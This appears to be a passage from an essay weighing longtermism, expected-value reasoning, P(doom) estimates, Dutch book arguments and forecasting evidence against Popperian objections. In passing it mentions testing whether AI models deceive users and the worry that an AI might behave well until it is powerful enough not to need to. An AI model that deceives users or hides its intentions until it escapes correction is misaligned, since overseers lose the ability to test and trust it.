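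Uncertainty about whether the AI grants work is not enough, however, to make the nets the better choice. Suppose Shivani thinks there is a 99% chance that the grants achieve nothing and a 1% chance that the original figure is right. She still saves 1,000 lives in expectation. The possibility that the grants do harm weakens the case for them far more. Suppose they have a 51% chance of lowering the risk by 0.001 percentage points and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The gift then saves 2,000 lives in expectation. If the two chances are swapped, it loses 2,000 lives in expectation. Shivani could not learn from any data which estimate is correct.

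Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to think safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. Their reply is plausible for research whose whole purpose is safety, but less obvious for particular recipients of funding. For example, the 2019 draft named OpenAI as one place where Shivani could fund safe AI, and people who worry about AI still disagree about whether money for OpenAI made the technology safer or just made it arrive sooner.

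### Infinitely many futures

Masrani also argued, more radically, that the expected size of the future is undefined. He began by showing that there are infinitely many possible futures. We can add to any list of them a future in which somebody shouts "1", another in which somebody shouts "2", and so on.

He then adapted an example from Deutsch, in which an endless row of balls alternates between white and black, so half of them seem to be black. The same balls can be rearranged to put two black ones after each white one. The black balls never run out, so the new row is still endless, but two thirds of it seems to be black. If the black balls represent the futures in which humanity dies out, the probability of extinction appears to depend on the order in which we list the futures.

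The trouble comes from counting every ball equally. No probability distribution can do that for an infinite set, because if each ball has the same positive probability the total is infinite, and if each has probability zero the total is zero. Unequal probabilities work perfectly well. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and let n be the number of tosses. There are infinitely many possible values of n, each with probability p = 1/2^n. These add up to 1, and the average number of tosses is

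1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2

We can likewise give the nth ball in the original row the probability 1/2^n. The black balls are in the even places, so their total probability is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Shuffling the row doesn't change this total, as long as each ball keeps its probability.

Masrani knew that infinite sets can carry probabilities, but he said they need a measure, a consistent rule for how much weight each part of the set gets, and that nobody has one for the set of possible futures. A measure is easy to write down, but it is hard to justify choosing one over another. This matters because rare, enormous outcomes can dominate an average. If, for every positive integer n, a future with 2^n people has probability 1/2^n, then every term in the expected-value sum equals 1 and the expected number of people is infinite.

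The estimates in the 2021 paper have a milder form of the same problem. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 0.01% credence in biological humans filling the Milky Way adds 10^32 to the expected number of future beings, and that it hardly matters how the other 99.99% is divided among smaller futures. They conclude that the expected number must be very large, but one could equally conclude that it depends almost entirely on the scenarios people know least about.

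### Dice, party guests and pizza

Several readers replied that Masrani's argument would also rule out ordinary probabilities. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that a die can land in infinitely many ways too, since somebody might shout any number while it is in the air, yet the probability of a one is still 1/6. Max Daniel's example of the party guests, from the discussion under Masrani's forum post, makes the same point. Daniel needed only one property of the future, the number of guests. The number of people alive in a trillion years is also a single property. Whether anyone can find a sensible distribution for it is a separate question, and Daniel thought that talk of infinite sets would not answer it.

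Owen Cotton-Barratt, a longtermist researcher who trained as a mathematician, thought the argument also proved too little. If we knew that the reachable universe was finite and would end by some date, the expected values would be defined again, but he doubted that Masrani would then drop his complaints. He was surely right. If no future can hold more than some maximum number of people, the average can't exceed that maximum, however many possible futures there are.

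In 2021 Masrani, in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, brought in a stronger example from decision theory, the Pasadena game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n dollars when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. So heads on the first toss wins $2, heads on the second loses $2, heads on the third wins about $2.67, and heads on the fourth loses $4. Multiplying each payoff by its probability, 1/2^n, gives the expected value

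1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

But if we add up the same terms in a different order, taking two losses after every win, we get

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + … ≈ 0.35

Rearranging the terms in the Pasadena game's expected value can give any total, because the gains and the losses each add up to infinity. Nothing in the game determines which order to use. The coin-tossing average above doesn't have this problem because all its terms are positive.

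The problem also spreads to ordinary choices. Masrani quotes an example about someone choosing between pizza and Chinese food, from a paper by the philosophers Mark Colyvan and Alan Hájek. Suppose this person gives some positive probability, however small, to playing the Pasadena game after either meal. The expected value of each meal then includes an undefined term, so it is undefined too. A Bayesian can't easily set the probability of the game to zero, since the game is not logically impossible.

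Undefined expected values are a problem for everyone who maximises expected value, including people who buy malaria nets. Cotton-Barratt had already remarked that nets also have indirect effects on the distant future, so a strict comparison would be between two undefined numbers. One way to avoid the problem is to assume that payoffs have an upper limit, though a Bayesian may be reluctant to give larger payoffs zero probability.

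Masrani's own solution was to treat probability as a tool. On this instrumentalist view, we give a die a 1/6 chance of landing on four because the assumption is useful, and we might choose another number if somebody dropped the die in sand. No rule of rationality forces us to attach a probability to every belief. He accepted that a longtermist may likewise assume there will be no Pasadena games and that some measure over futures exists. He called this "a perfectly legitimate response", but said that the longtermist must then defend these assumptions with data or a physical theory.

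This concedes most of the mathematical argument. If a longtermist may assume a measure, the expected size of the future can be defined, and the dispute returns to whether anybody has good grounds for the numbers. Masrani thinks Popper's argument about future knowledge rules out any theory of society's long-term future. That goes too far for some of the inputs, since astronomers have a theory of how long the Earth will stay habitable. But Masrani's objection stands for two other numbers, because astronomers have no theory that yields a 1% chance of civilisation lasting that long, and nobody has data showing that spending $1 billion cuts the risk from AI by 0.001 percentage points.

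### Effects that fade

Masrani also argued that we should prefer good things to happen sooner, since we are less likely to reach a more distant future. Greaves and MacAskill do not give future people's welfare less weight merely because it comes later, but they agree that uncertainty about reaching the future matters. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled this uncertainty in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023).

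Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year in full health. Research to prevent an existential catastrophe would raise the probability that civilisation survives the next thousand years. He sets this increase at 2 × 10^−14, a deliberately low figure.

Even if the research succeeds, a later event may cancel its effect. Another catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or, had humanity died out, a new intelligent species might eventually have taken its place. Tarsney gives such events a constant rate r per year, so the chance that the original difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt). If v(t) is the value of civilisation in year t, the expected value of the research is

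p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

In one version of the model, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. The integral is then v/r, and if v is about 6 billion QALYs a year, the research is worth 0.00012/r. This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below 0.000000012, or roughly one cancelling event every 80 million years. The rate for a civilisation confined to one planet is probably higher.

In the other version, humanity spreads through space in all directions, so the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. The integral grows roughly as 1/r^4, so halving r makes the research about sixteen times as valuable, compared with twice as valuable in the version where humanity stays on Earth. The research has the higher expected value if r is below 0.000135, or about one event in 7,400 years, and Tarsney thinks most plausible values of r are lower.

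Tarsney then allows for uncertainty between the models. Suppose we give the space version a probability of one in a thousand. Within that version, we give a probability of one in a thousand to r being at most one in a million, and one in a million to people capturing enough starlight for the average star to support 10^25 lives. The research then has over 100 billion times the expected value of the health programmes. But the chance that all three suppositions are true and that the $1 million makes the difference is about 2 × 10^−26. Tarsney concludes that longtermism holds if we are willing to act on probabilities this small, and that the case is less clear if we are not.

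Refusing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs also has difficult consequences, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in work that Greaves and MacAskill discuss. Suppose someone who is certain to save a thousand people can trade that for a 99% chance of saving vastly more, then trade again for 99% of that probability and a vastly larger prize, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 2,000 of them the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. To avoid this outcome, they must turn down one of the trades, however large the prize, or deny that a series of improvements must lead to something better than its starting point.

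Greaves and MacAskill doubt that society needs to approach such extremes. People wear helmets to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, and by their figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. They are less sure about individual donors, since Shivani's $10,000 has only a one-in-ten-billion chance. But Tarsney's cautious value of p implies that even the full $1 billion has only a one-in-fifty-billion chance. The two estimates for $1 billion differ by a factor of 500,000, and nobody has the data to choose between them.

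## Should decisions about AI risk rest on probabilities?

Chugg and Masrani think people should stop making estimates that no data can settle. In November 2024 they appeared on Doom Debates, a podcast about the dangers of AI hosted by the software engineer Liron Shapira. He asked for their P(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Neither gave him a number during the nearly three-hour episode, *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024).

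Chugg said that any figure he gave would be a hunch that changed from day to day, and that he wouldn't defend it or bet on it. Masrani said he refuses on principle to put numbers on his beliefs. He wouldn't say whether the chance of humanity collapsing within a century was more than one in a million. But he readily said that he believed AI doom belongs in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse.

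### Counted risks and guessed risks

Their main reason was that people have good grounds for some probabilities and none for others. Astronomers have counted asteroids, can explain how often they come near the Earth, and know something about how to deflect them. Chugg said that nobody has a comparable model of geopolitics or AI. Both objected to Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in a million for asteroids and comets and about one in ten for AI. Masrani said that Ord was comparing measurements with guesses, a complaint he had already made about Greaves and MacAskill.

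Ord warns that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. An error of that size would hardly affect the comparison, because the two figures differ by a factor of 100,000. But a threefold margin of error looks too small for AI. In *robin hanson and liron shapira debate ai x risk*, after two hours of arguing about it, Shapira puts his own P(doom) at about 50% and the economist Robin Hanson's at under 1%.

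To avoid using numbers, Shapira told his guests that living in this century feels to him like walking on a rickety bridge, and asked whether the bridge felt solid to them. Masrani said it did. Shapira then asked about the worst evening of the Cuban missile crisis, and Masrani agreed that he wouldn't have called the bridge solid then. Masrani was also willing to rate how strongly he believes something from one to ten, as patients do on a doctor's questionnaire, as long as nobody called the rating a probability.

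Masrani's ten-point scale is too coarse for this subject. A one-in-fifty risk and a one-in-a-million risk would both get the lowest rating, though the first is 20,000 times as likely. Shapira said he couldn't tell whether the chance of nuclear war this century was 1%, 5% or 90%, but he was confident that it was more than ten times the chance of an asteroid impact. That comparison seems sensible, but he could not have made it on Masrani's scale.

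Chugg had a better argument for leaving numbers out. If Shapira puts the risk of nuclear war at one in ten and a political scientist puts it at one in fifty, they will ask each other why and then talk about alliances, incentives and weapons. Chugg thinks only those arguments are useful, and that a new number at the end adds nothing. But the numbers at the start were useful too, because two people who both call nuclear war "a real possibility" might never discover that they disagree.

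### The Dutch book

Bayesians also argue that anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability is irrational. In their argument, someone with credence 0.6 in a claim regards $0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and would buy or sell at that price. If they also have credence 0.6 in the claim's negation, they will pay $1.20 for the two tickets. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so they lose $0.20 whatever happens. If both credences were 0.4, they would sell the two tickets for $0.80 and then owe $1. They avoid a guaranteed loss only if the two credences add up to 1.

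Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A bookmaker can exploit violations of the other probability axioms in similar ways, but cannot make a Dutch book against someone whose credences satisfy all the axioms.

A related argument doesn't involve money. It scores credences by adding up their squared distances from the truth, where a true claim has the value 1 and a false claim has the value 0. If exactly one of two claims is true, credences of 0.6 in each score 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever claim is true. Credences of 0.5 in each score 0.50, so they are closer to the truth in either case. Elliott Thornley used both arguments against Masrani and concluded that we have to assign probabilities even to claims about how many people will exist in the future.

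Masrani, in *The Credence Assumption*, replies that the arguments apply only to people who have already agreed to represent their beliefs by numbers. He focuses on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which derives the rules of probability from three assumptions: an agent's belief is a real number; belief in "not P" depends only on belief in P; and belief in "P and Q" depends only on belief in Q and on belief in P given Q. Masrani calls the first the credence assumption and declines to make it. He writes that these "laws of rationality", unlike the laws of physics, disappear when people stop assuming them.

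The credence assumption, that every belief is a single number, is strong because it implies that any two claims can be compared by likelihood. A person must then consider an AI catastrophe by 2100 more likely than a cure for Alzheimer's disease by 2040, less likely, or exactly as likely, even though many people would say that they don't know.

Masrani is wrong that the Dutch book argument rests on Cox's theorem. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had worked out the argument by the early 1930s, and Cox published his theorem in 1946. This error matters little, because the Dutch book argument also assigns each belief a single betting price. Masrani's reply to Thornley succeeds, because someone who assigns no probabilities to a claim and its negation can't have probabilities that fail to add up to 1.

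Refusing to have credences is easier than refusing to make choices, however. A commenter under Masrani's forum post *re longtermism a response to the ea forum part 2* gave up the claim about beliefs and made the argument about bets instead. The commenter invited Masrani to name the odds at which he would buy and sell bets on an event and on its negation, so that his wallet could settle the matter. (The commenter no longer endorses the comment, but the argument still needs an answer.)

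Masrani can decline to bet with strangers, but a government can lose money in the same way by buying insurance, even if none of its ministers believe in credences. Suppose one ministry pays $60 million for insurance that pays $100 million if next year's rainfall is below average, and another pays $60 million for insurance that pays $100 million if it isn't. The government has spent $120 million and will get back $100 million, so it loses $20 million whatever the rainfall.

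Avoiding such losses doesn't require exact numbers. Someone might pay at most $0.20 for a ticket on a claim and refuse to sell one for less than $0.70, which is equivalent to paying at most $0.30 for the opposite ticket. A bookmaker who sold them both tickets would collect at most $0.50 and owe $1, so there is no Dutch book. Masrani mentions Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory, which gives each claim two values, as one alternative to credences.

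Both guests had ranges of this kind. Shapira offered them $1,000 against their $10 on either side of the 2024 presidential election, and Chugg said he would take it. Risking $10 to win $1,000 is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above about 1%, so being willing to take either side suggests a probability between about 1% and 99%. Chugg agreed that he would eventually refuse if Shapira kept lowering the $1,000. He didn't mind calling this an expected value, as long as nobody confused it with one that a statistician had calculated from data.

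Some decisions can't be left at a range of probabilities, because doing nothing is one of the options. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 million and would certainly prevent an accident that would cost $1 billion. If only money matters, the measure is worth buying when the chance of the accident exceeds 1%. Officials don't have to write down a probability, but they do have to buy the measure or not, and a sensible discussion will be about whether the risk is above 1%.

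### Scoring the forecasters

Shapira's strongest evidence that some probabilities are reliable even without a large set of similar cases came from the prediction market Manifold. Its users bet on all kinds of single events, and its prices are well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the prices imply. About 68% of the events priced at 70% happened.

Masrani answered that forecasts are well calibrated only over short periods, perhaps a year, and that the record looks better than it should because it includes easy questions, such as whether planes will fly next Christmas. Shapira thought that accepting calibration over one year conceded almost the whole debate. The concession is important because prediction markets cover events such as a Russian invasion of Ukraine, for which nobody has a table of frequencies. But it doesn't help much with P(doom). Shapira himself doesn't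 trust market prices for it, because nobody can collect winnings after the end of the world.

He offered a private bet instead, in which someone would give him $1,000 now and he would pay back double, with interest, in twenty years if people were still alive. Ignoring the interest, he gains on average if the chance of survival is below 50%. The bet gives him a reason to be honest about his belief, but it can't show whether the belief is well founded.

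Chugg wanted evidence of accuracy as well as calibration. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, but these forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. This forecaster's Brier score, the average of the squared errors, is 0.25, and a perfect score is 0. Chugg said that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, typically score about 0.2, which he took to mean that they are right 60 to 65% of the time. He promised to reconsider if their accuracy rose to between 70 and 85%.

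His conversion is possible but not the only one. A calibrated forecaster could score 0.2 with 60% accuracy, by being certain about a fifth of the questions and guessing the rest. One who was 72% confident about every question would get about the same score with 72% accuracy, which is within the range that would make Chugg reconsider. Accuracy also depends on the questions. Shapira objected that nobody can predict chaotic events well, however well they reason.

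AI forecasters may soon provide a better test of Chugg's sceptical explanation of human scores. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes them as close to the best humans and improving quickly. If they level off there, people have probably been near the limit of how predictable the world is. If they far surpass the best humans, Chugg's explanation will look much weaker.

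Even then, the evidence will be about the near future for some time. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, notes in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the questions resolved so far on a leading AI forecasting benchmark are mostly the ones with the shortest horizons. The research on human superforecasters has the same limit. Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) reports that the project's questions generally looked between one month and one year ahead.

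### A tournament about extinction

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led that project, has warned against forecasting world politics ten years ahead. He nevertheless helped the Forecasting Research Institute run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, which included questions about events up to 2100. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of whom specialised in a particular risk such as AI or nuclear war. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then worked in teams that mixed superforecasters and experts. The organisers paid for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy, hoping that the two groups would learn from each other.

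After months of argument, the AI experts and superforecasters remained roughly as far apart as before. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%. The persistent disagreement is awkward for Chugg's view that argument should replace numbers, and equally so for anyone who hoped that rational people would converge on one number.

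In 2025 the institute checked the questions that had come due. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts had been about equally accurate. Both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

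The experts had given the actual outcome on that question 3.7 times the probability, so they did better by that factor. This doesn't justify trusting their extinction estimate more by the same factor, because a forecast of extinction combines a view about how fast AI will improve with a view about whether very capable AI would kill people, and the Olympiad tested only the first. Someone could expect rapid progress and still think the result will be harmless. The institute also found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how worried they were about extinction.

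Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle the matter either. Nobody would be left to check the estimates if humanity went extinct, and survival would be only weak evidence for the lower one. Suppose we start out thinking the 3% and 0.38% estimates are equally likely to be right. The probability of survival is 0.97 under the first and 0.9962 under the second, so by Bayes' theorem, survival would raise our credence in the second from 50% to 50.7%.

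Short-run scores still help identify which forecasters understand what an AI catastrophe would depend on, such as how quickly models improve or how often safety measures fail. Forecasters who get these right have passed a test of part of the argument, and their predictions about 2100 deserve less trust if they keep getting them wrong.

### Removing evils and correcting errors

In "Utopia and Violence", a 1947 lecture reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper advised reformers, who must act without knowing the future, to fight concrete evils instead of trying to build an ideal society. People who disagree about the ideal society can still agree that hunger and disease are bad, and they can soon see whether a remedy works. They can't settle by argument which distant ideal is best, so Popper feared that those in power would impose theirs by force. He also held that nobody may sacrifice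 one generation for the sake of later ones.

Chugg built on this view in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*. Solving a problem usually creates new ones, as when painkillers led to an opioid epidemic and cars led to crashes. People discover these new problems by watching what happens, and then correct them. Chugg argued that someone aiming at effects a thousand years away gets no such feedback, so longtermism destroys the means of correcting mistakes. He added that attention is limited, and that longtermists in charge a century ago would have ignored measles and factory farming.

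This objection is strong against a plan for the year 3000, but weaker against most of what longtermists fund. Chugg himself said that preventing pandemics and nuclear war would remain priorities without longtermism, because those dangers exist now. Researchers who test whether an AI model deceives its users can get an answer within days. Such work follows Popper's advice whether or not its funders are motivated by concern for 10^15 future people.

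Masrani describes decision-making in similar terms. People invent options, and criticism eliminates the bad ones, much as natural selection eliminates harmful mutations. He responds to the worry that this would let him endorse whatever he liked by imagining someone who tells their family they have taken up drinking and driving. The family would criticise the decision, and their criticism would not be arbitrary.

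A family will object to a relative driving home drunk, even though most drunk drivers get home safely. They object because the chance of killing someone is too high, so their criticism already relies on a judgement of probability. A commenter on Masrani's post made this point more generally by separating the standard for a good decision from the method of reaching one. Climbers measure success by altitude, but staring at the altimeter is a bad way to climb. Likewise, people might decide by talking and taking advice, and still need expected value to explain why one risky decision is better than another.

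### Mistakes that nobody survives

Masrani describes a robot that learns the consequences of its actions by bumping into walls. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that humanity can't deal with existential risks by this kind of trial and error, because there would be no opportunity to learn from the error.

Popper's followers can reply that criticism doesn't have to wait for the disaster. Popper liked to say that people can let their theories die in their place. Engineers can reject a bad bridge design before building it, and AI developers can look for dangerous behaviour in small models before they build large ones. But this only works if the fault shows up early, and people like Shapira worry that a system might behave well until it is powerful enough not to need to.

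Deutsch replies differently, arguing in *The Beginning of Infinity* that only knowledge and wealth, not caution, can protect people from dangers nobody has foreseen. A civilisation that had stopped inventing things in 1900 would be helpless against an asteroid today. Delay therefore does carry risks, some of them irreversible, but with AI the new knowledge may itself be the danger. To decide whether going faster or slower is safer, people still have to compare the two risks and ask which is more likely.

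Chugg's principle gives a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on estimating the size of the future. He wrote that the best people can do is to protect their ability to make progress and correct mistakes, and they can't do either if they are dead. But the principle offers no way to decide how much to spend on a danger that may not be real.

### Why trust a theory that has passed its tests?

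Popper recommended acting on the best-tested theory available. The philosopher Wesley Salmon asked why, most fully in his paper "Rational Prediction" (1981), since corroboration, as Popper defined it, covers only past tests. Suppose an engineer can predict when a wing will crack either from a well-tested theory of metal fatigue or by asking a fortune-teller. The engineer seems to have no reason to prefer the theory unless past tests are a guide to the future, and if Popper accepts that they are, he is relying on the induction he rejected.

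Popper replied that nothing is more rational than following the theory that has best survived criticism, although it may fail next time. This doesn't answer Salmon, who wanted to know why following it is rational for someone who needs the prediction to come true. David Miller, Popper's co-author on the probability proof, argued that the engineer doesn't need a reason in favour of the theory. The fortune-teller's past errors are an objection to relying on the fortune-teller, and the theory faces no such objection because it hasn't been wrong.

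But other theories have passed every test that the standard theory of metal has passed. On one of them, metal behaves as engineers expect until next Tuesday and then becomes very weak. Deutsch discussed a similar case in *The Fabric of Reality*, a theory on which gravity works normally except when a particular person jumps off a tower. He rejected it because it adds an unexplained exception. That is a legitimate criticism, and engineers would surely agree with it, but Salmon could still ask why we should expect the world to fit our preference for good explanations.

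Engineers have tested the theory they prefer for decades by breaking test pieces. But an official who must decide whether to allow the release of a far more capable AI will have to act on a conjecture that nobody has severely tested.
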